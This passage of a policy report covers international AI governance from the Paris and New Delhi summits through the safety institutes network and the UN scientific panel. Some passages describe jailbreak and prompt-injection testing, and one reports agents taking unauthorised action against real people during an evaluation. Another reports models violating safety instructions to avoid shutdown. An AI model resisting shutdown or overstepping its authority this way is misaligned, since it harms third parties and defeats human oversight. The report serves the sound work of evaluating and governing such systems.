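Many groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were bitterly disappointed by Paris. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to endorse the statement because it was so vague. According to RUSI, the safety community had expected priorities to change but thought governments would still respect the work begun at Bletchley.

Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". It wanted governments to make companies be open about the safety plans they had promised in Seoul, and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and of autonomous models. Anthropic is the kind of large company that Vance had told governments to distrust. Its requests also went beyond cooperation. The first was for democracies to keep the lead in AI and govern the supply chain for chips, which would have made a summit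 on those lines awkward for China to attend.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, shared some of Vance's suspicion of incumbents, but observed that company executives kept raising alarms even though they had little incentive to do so under the new administration. The international report, which seemed well protected from industry influence, also described serious risks. In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage still liked parts of the speech. He thought Vance's remark about safety concerns acknowledged the problem more clearly than a leaked draft of the summit statement had. He also thought protecting models from theft could win support from both American parties, whereas "safety" had acquired a bad reputation in some circles.

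Others welcomed the change. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary style of regulation. Tasioulas and colleagues also approved of the move away from talk of existential threats, but because it left room for human rights, inclusion and the future of work. They regretted that the democracies had failed to agree on anything in its place. They also noted an inconsistency in the American position, since one priority of the statement the United States refused to sign was preventing market concentration, which ought to appeal to someone worried about dominant companies.

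Some critics thought Paris had failed even on its own terms. David Leslie, of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, told Euronews (2025) that the summit should have dealt more with fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and with access to computing power. The summit therefore disappointed some of those who wanted more on global inequality as well as those who wanted more on frontier risk. Because it had achieved so little, some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and working through the UN and existing bodies instead.

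### New Delhi: seven pillars and voluntary initiatives

The summits continued anyway, with India hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits, and as a display of India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China.

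The declaration is organised around seven pillars, or "chakras". The fullest view of how governments arrived at its wording is a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which EU officials circulated on 10 February. It opens in nearly the same words as the adopted text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published. In the draft, each pillar comes with at least one initiative:

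| Pillar | Initiative in the draft |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
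| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on efficient AI systems and infrastructure |

Governments commit to very little in the draft. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and governments merely "take note of" most of the initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that does not imply approval. The security pillar comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley, with governments recognising "the importance of security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the draft.

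The declaration's 88 original endorsers were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala later brought the total to 91. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom are all among them. The declaration therefore has the backing of both leading AI powers, which neither Seoul nor Paris achieved.

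Britain's endorsement in New Delhi is hard to square with its explanation for refusing in Paris in 2025. The New Delhi draft contains no more practical detail on global governance than critics found in the Paris statement, and it does not mention national security. Perhaps Britain expected less of a text that openly required nothing, or did not want to offend India. But the United States also refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi, which gives some support to the explanation that Tasioulas and colleagues offered.

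Companies made two promises in New Delhi too, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One concerns evidence on how people use AI, and the other concerns testing whether models work well across languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that organisations and governments will develop data and benchmarks for "under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Participants remain free to choose their own tools and methods.

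The New Delhi commitments have "frontier" in their title, but they concern how useful models are and who benefits from them. In Seoul, companies had promised to define intolerable risks and, in the extreme case, not to build a model. The New Delhi work on languages could still help with safety, because a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Telugu or Swahili. But a company could keep both pledges in full and release a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

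### The four texts compared

The four summits produced different kinds of texts, including two from Seoul, but the texts can be compared on the points that matter most for frontier models. The New Delhi column is based on the draft of 10 February 2026.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Models that evade human oversight or help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons | Risks to "information integrity", but no catastrophic ones | None; "potential security aspects" |
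| Testing before release | Developers should use "safety testing"; a smaller group planned government tests | "credible external evaluations" | None | None; "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Thresholds | None | "proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Named follow-up | A research network and a meeting in 2024 | The threshold proposals | A platform and incubator, and observatories on jobs | Voluntary platforms, principles and playbooks |

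Governments were more specific in Seoul than at Bletchley, but in Paris they dropped everything covered by the rows on frontier risk. In New Delhi they removed most of what was left. Every summit created some kind of follow-up, as the last row shows, but from Paris onwards the new projects were about access, work and science.

### Did wider agreement cost content?

The comparison suggests that governments gained wider agreement by accepting less specific text. The numbers fit this fairly well. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China, agreed the most specific text, while the least specific has the most endorsers, including the United States and China. This pattern is easy to explain, since every additional government can object to a sentence, and the easiest way to satisfy all of them is to delete it.

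The Paris summit fits this pattern less well, because the United States and Britain declined to endorse the text even after governments dropped the thresholds. If reports of the American objections are accurate, the United States declined because of material France had added on inclusion and the environment.

New Delhi is the better example. The draft leaves out the vocabulary of both Bletchley and Paris. It does not contain the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "sustainable", it treats energy as a matter of efficiency, and it includes an assurance about "respecting national sovereignty". Washington and Beijing could both accept what remained, apparently because it required nothing of either.

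There is no sign that anyone at either summit traded away thresholds for endorsements. France and India seem to have picked their themes first, for their own reasons, and the change of government in Washington in January 2025 would have made a strong safety text difficult whatever the host wanted. Bletchley also showed that serious language can win broad support. China and the United States both endorsed its 2023 text about catastrophic harm, although that text did not oblige them to do anything about it.

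### The hosts' case

India can reasonably answer the charge that it changed the subject by saying that the subject was too narrow. Narendra Modi described the summit's aim as "leveraging the power of AI for the welfare of our planet" and said that more than 100 countries were represented (India's Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also called for watermarks on AI content and more vigilance about child safety. These are safety concerns about harm that reaches ordinary users now. His minister Vaishnaw had also called for inclusion and fair access to computing power.

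This is a legitimate view of what AI governance is for. A health ministry in a poor country has little use for an agreement about models it will never build, but it may urgently want to know whether a diagnostic tool works in its patients' language and who will pay for the computing. Rich countries also cannot expect a poor country's government to help enforce rules on frontier models if it gets nothing in return.

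The argument is a good one for adding access and development to the agenda, but a much weaker one for taking severe risks off it. The ministers in Seoul had already adopted a statement on "safety, innovation and inclusivity", which showed that one text could cover all three as well as a plan for thresholds. Poorer countries also have a direct interest in frontier safety, since an engineered virus would reach them too, and many have weaker hospitals. The hosts could fairly answer that thresholds had already failed once, and that a summit of 100 countries was never going to settle them.

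### Geneva in 2027

The summits continued despite the doubts that European officials voiced after Paris. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would host the next one, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of preparations. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event is expected to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

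The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings back the word "safe", but it is about how people use AI, whereas the Seoul thresholds were about which models companies should build and release at all. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a minister said at a UN meeting in July 2026 that Switzerland also wants developing countries' participation on the agenda. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider has promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, he did not single out the unfinished work on thresholds, but the priorities are broad enough that a government could still propose it, and outsiders can ask for it in the public consultations the organisers are holding before the summit.

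## The network of government AI institutes

While the summits moved on to other subjects, the government institutes that test AI models kept working together. Ten countries and the EU had said in the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024 that they wanted to link these institutes. They did so on 21 November 2024, when institutes and government offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

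The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the text published by the UK government, Germany and Italy signed in Seoul, but neither became a founding member, while Kenya joined without having signed. China neither signed nor joined. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called its absence notable, because China had attended the Bletchley summit. China has since set up its own counterpart body, which is not a member.

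The United States was the first chair. According to *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), a notice from the American standards body ANSI, the members had three priorities: managing the risks of synthetic content such as faked video, testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, along with the results of a first joint test and a joint statement on risk assessment.

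The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" in its mission statement. The Network has no authority over whether a company may release a model, although one member, the EU's AI Office, is also a regulator within the EU.

### Two models in ten languages

The Network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The language part of the second test is the best example of how these tests work, because *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes each step.

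The institutes wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also hold in other languages, and whether an AI model can reliably score the answers. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google.

The institutes took 699 English prompts from existing public collections. Some were attempts at jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

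Singapore's institute gave the prompts to both models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether that affected the results. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes judged the same answers, using a guide Singapore had written. Each institute took one to three languages. Where a person and the AI judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

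On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

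The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. In most of these disagreements, the tested model had begun with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt, for example, asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what to consider and recommended asking a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the idea.

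The institutes also differed in how they worked. Canada's, which was responsible for Cantonese, translated only part of the prompts and judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The Canadian context made some prompts useless. For example, a request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright, but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Two institutes could therefore follow the same guide and correctly reach different verdicts on the same answer. Governments that wanted a shared risk threshold would first have to settle many such differences, although there would probably be fewer over nerve agents than over copyright.

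Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, try several AI judges, use more human annotators and run each test more than once. Their own scores are only indicative because they came from a single run per language and a small pool of annotators. The institutes did not reveal which score belonged to which model. This was reasonable in an exercise about methods, but it meant that the results put no pressure on Mistral or Google.

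### Who designs the tests and who runs them

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the institutes applied some of these lessons. They used two AI judges instead of one and added Hindi. They gave agents simulated tools and watched how the agents used them. In some tasks, an agent had to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the user's task and ignored the instruction. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

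Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role in all three exercises and found this division of work typical. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the difference. The documents do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

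The division of labour may affect quality. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the Network, and Kenya's institute had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least influence, though they do not claim that this caused the errors.

They also found that the United States took no part in the third exercise, and by November 2026 they had found no fourth.

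### Four new names

Between February 2025 and May 2026, the word "safety" disappeared from the names of four bodies.

| Date | Old name | New name | Change of mandate | Staff and membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Small: more work on crime, but safety research continues | Growing staff |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Clear: security guidelines and voluntary industry standards | More agencies in its national security taskforce |
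| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Clear: narrower, centred on test methods | Same ten members, with the UK as coordinator |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | Clear: broader, with innovation, adoption and American AI | New members invited |

The change at the British institute was mostly in name. Since February 2025, AISI has published work on loss of control, on models' ability to copy themselves and on sabotage by AI agents. In February 2026, it announced that total funding for its project on AI alignment (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend) had reached £27 million. It still describes itself as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". It has also published more on fraud and other crime, which fits the new name.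 AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, and in December 2025 the UK government (2025) called its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

The American institute's mandate changed when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. But it continued to study dangerous capabilities. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, reports that its taskforce on national security risks has kept expanding and by May 2026 included people from more than ten agencies.

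The Network's members chose their new name at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and links it to public trust and the adoption of AI. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a change of mandate as well as name. That seems right, because of the three priorities from San Francisco, testing is now the centre of the work and synthetic content no longer appears in the Network's description of itself.

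The American consortium changed the most. It brings together companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI with non-profits and state and local governments. FedScoop reported that the consortium would keep some of its earlier work, but its aims now include promoting AI developed in the United States, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). MeriTalk reported that existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, which a change of name alone would not have required.

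Money is harder to trace than mandates, because the public statements about these changes concern names and aims and tell little about budgets.

### Agreement on how to test

The first product of the renamed Network was a list of points on which its members agreed, published in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight. Evaluators should:

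- decide what a test is for before designing it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the test conditions to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
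- state how uncertain the results are and design tests that resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of these, but five questions remained open. Members had not settled what evaluators should test first when time and money are short, how much they should publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. They had also not agreed whether a test needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. A risk threshold depends on such a theory, because without one a high score on a chemistry test does not show that anybody is in danger. So almost two years after ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on thresholds, the institutes were still discussing whether tests need the theories that thresholds depend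 on.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results from different tests comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping records and fixing common faults. Three institutes also published their own answers to open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except about details that would help someone misuse a model or cheat on the test. Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

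The Network addresses the guidance to third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. The guidance does not require developers to give evaluators access to their models, follow it in their own tests or delay a release because of a bad result. It could still matter indirectly, by giving regulators in Brussels or Sacramento an agreed description of a good test if they ever have to decide whether a company's tests were good enough.

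### A British test of American models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier ones, no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

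Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected it to hold out much longer.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Still, the test measured the models' capabilities, and the older model failed every attempt. Anyone who stole one of the newer models or got around its safeguards could use its capabilities.

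Tests like this carry risks too. Earlier in 2026, AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

### Who could act on the finding

OpenAI was in the best position to respond. It calls a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had already written that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming Astra model, and that it had stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and AISI's test was valuable because its results independently support that rating. But OpenAI still decided for itself whether its safeguards were good enough for release, as companies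 had reserved the right to do in Seoul.

AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November but published the results about two weeks after the launch. Governments that relied on the public report could therefore learn of the results, and act on them, only once the model was on sale.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their resilience. Governments in Canada or Kenya could similarly warn their own hospitals and banks, but they cannot make OpenAI change the model, and membership of the Network gives them no right to request changes. They could not easily repeat the test either, because OpenAI would have to provide a version without safeguards. AISI itself gets access through voluntary agreements with developers.

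Only two other authorities have much influence over OpenAI. The United States is its home country and has had a voluntary framework since June 2026 for seeing top models before release. The EU's AI Office can hold OpenAI to its duties under the AI Act, and a finding from another Network member would be useful evidence. Their power to act comes from US or EU law, and the Network contributes by making their officials more likely to trust a British result.

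### Why the technical work survived

The Network may have survived because it stayed out of politics. Work such as finding better ways to score AI models' answers in Telugu requires no concessions from governments and threatens no company. All ten members remained after the change of government in Washington, even though the United States refused to endorse the summit statement in Paris.

The American government describes its participation in partly political terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the aims of CAISI's participation include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and helping to "counter authoritarian influence". NIST also says the agreed points reflect much of CAISI's own work. The United States seems to have stayed because the Network had become useful to it, and China's absence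 probably made staying easier.

A harsher explanation is that the Network survived by giving up its purpose. This criticism is hard to answer if the purpose was to help governments restrain dangerous models together. Members removed "safety" from the Network's name and have published no joint test since July 2025. Their guidance explains how to measure a model but sets no common rule for what should follow from the result.

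Drafting thresholds was never the Network's job. The ministers in Seoul did not ask the institutes to do it, and the joint tests were about methods from the beginning. Institutes were already doing the most sensitive testing alone or in pairs. The British and American institutes together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. They also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, more than a year after both institutes had changed their names. Britain has also made separate agreements with Australia and with Germany, which is outside the Network.

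The renaming therefore did less harm than one might expect, at least to research on dangerous capabilities. The bigger loss is that the ten members no longer appear to test models together. A member such as Kenya can learn from the Network how to run a good test, but for results on the most capable models it depends on what the UK and US governments choose to share.

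## Scientific reports and the United Nations

The institutes in the Network worked on how to test AI models. Governments also wanted scientists to agree on what is known about AI's risks, and two bodies now write reports for that purpose, though neither recommends policies. One grew out of the Bletchley summit and focuses on the safety of general-purpose AI. The other belongs to the United Nations and covers almost every civilian use and effect of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

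### The report commissioned at Bletchley

The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government first published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit.

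Governments advise on the report but do not control it. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. A government that nominates an adviser therefore does not endorse the findings or promise to act on them, but it can hardly claim later that it was unaware of them.

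Both editions described serious risks, and in the second the evidence was firmer for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio gave the example of attackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in late 2025, allegedly with the Chinese state's backing. He said that models had become useful to hackers much faster than defenders had learned to detect and block such attacks. In his view, the next step was "in the hands of the policymakers".

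Policymakers did not take up the International AI Safety Report at the next summit. Both editions came out within weeks of a meeting of heads of government, but this timing was not enough to put severe risks back on the agenda.

### Forty experts for the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to supply evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which governments would discuss it. It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the result "a significant step forward" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). At the UN a month later, however, the White House official Michael Kratsios rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally (Axios, 2025).

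The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They came from more than 2,600 candidates who answered an open call, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members come from 37 countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each. Chinese scientists take part in joint work on AI risk through the panel but not through the Network's tests, because China has no institute in the Network.

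The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It must write an annual report and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The resolution limits it to the non-military domain, so it considers how a private person might use AI to make a biological weapon but excludes military programmes.

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

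### What the panel found

The panel's main finding on frontier models is that capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", because companies design most of the methods for testing their own models' safety and choose most of the test data that government experts see, although some disclosures are mandatory.

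The findings on cyberattacks are the most concrete. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. These fixes make Firefox safer, but an attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws.

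The panel reports that models in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These laboratory results do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. The panel's claims about biological risks are more cautious than those about loss of control. It cites studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

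Much of the report is about who benefits from AI and who has a say in it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%. Models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

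The panel's report is only partly independent of the one commissioned at Bletchley. Bengio helped to lead both, and the panel cites the earlier report for several central points, including the remark about developer goodwill and the dilemma of acting before the evidence is complete. The more important difference is in who agreed, since the panel's broad agreement included scientists from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, though members did not have to endorse every point. Ressa described the text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

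### No recommendations

At the launch, journalists pressed the co-chairs on what governments should do. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, one asked what concrete commitment they would push for in Geneva the following week, and another asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. The second question was topical because the US government had just allowed Anthropic to restore two models that it had forced the company to withdraw.

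Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it left them out. This argument is strong because the panel's members come from rival powers. A proposal for an international testing body could have split them, and a government that disliked it would have had an excuse to dismiss the findings too.

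The panel does not keep strictly to this rule, however. It writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is advice. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The members seem to have avoided specific proposals about frontier models but made some general ones.

### How independent is the panel?

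Governments had already argued about the panel's independence while negotiating the resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had left open how its independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated" (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They consider this question more fundamental than anything in the findings, because the panel's value comes from its independence.

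The panel does not appear to have replied to them directly, but its report describes some safeguards. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. UN rules on conduct apply to them, and the staff who helped with drafting answer to the panel on content. The report also lists the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund.

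These safeguards are real, but outsiders cannot check most of them. The report's member list gives countries but not employers, so readers cannot tell from it who works for an AI company. A UN office also coordinates the panel's secretariat, which makes the favourable remark about a UN platform a little awkward. None of this shows that anyone influenced the findings. The panel could answer much of the criticism by publishing members' interests with its next report and explaining how it settles disagreements.

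### Two days in Geneva

Ressa had told reporters that the "prescribing" would happen at the Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 people. By either count, the Dialogue was far more inclusive than Bletchley.

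The United States took part only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Germany, by comparison, sent its digital minister. Uruguay delivered a joint statement for the Group of 77 and China (2026), a negotiating bloc that represents developing countries and includes China.

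The United Nations had arranged the agenda in four clusters:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- capacity-building and access to AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including whether different countries' rules are compatible
- human rights, transparency and human oversight.

In the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. This was close to what ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose two years earlier. But most of his remarks on safety concerned children, and his new safety proposal was that companies pledge to test any system a child can reach. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss military AI.

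### Why governments put capacity first

Before the meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU, which helped run the consultations, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society organisations, put safety first.

The result fits India's case for access as a summit host. Every government has an equal seat in a universal forum, but very few have a frontier developer at home. A delegate from a small country can hope to return from Geneva with a training programme, cheaper computing or a share of a new fund, while a rule on testing models would offer nothing comparable. Academics and campaigners do not have to secure benefits for a country, so they can more easily put the general danger first.

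*Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026) describes a February meeting of diplomats at which governments said they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. Safety and development also overlap. According to the panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Paying for a testing laboratory in Nairobi would therefore serve both.

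The ranking is also a rough measure because anyone could send in a submission, so the results do not represent all governments or academics. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the most. "Safety" could also refer to many concerns, from chatbots that harm children to models that help make weapons, so the consultation does not show that most of these groups wanted limits on frontier models.

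Even so, the difference helps to explain why such limits are unlikely to start in a universal forum. Most of its members have good reasons to focus on access, and the two countries whose companies matter most can ignore the forum. Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the emphasis on access for another reason. They think the UN assumes too readily that more access to AI is good, and they point out that opportunities and capacity came before safety and human rights on the agenda.

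### What the co-chairs could report

Governments adopted no joint declaration in Geneva. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from it:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
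- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them requires sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring the parties together.

The four areas of convergence do not include Guterres's common baselines for frontier systems or the prohibitions that five coalitions of civil society groups had requested. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), the coalitions asked the co-chairs to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This request was more specific about severe risks than anything in the four areas.

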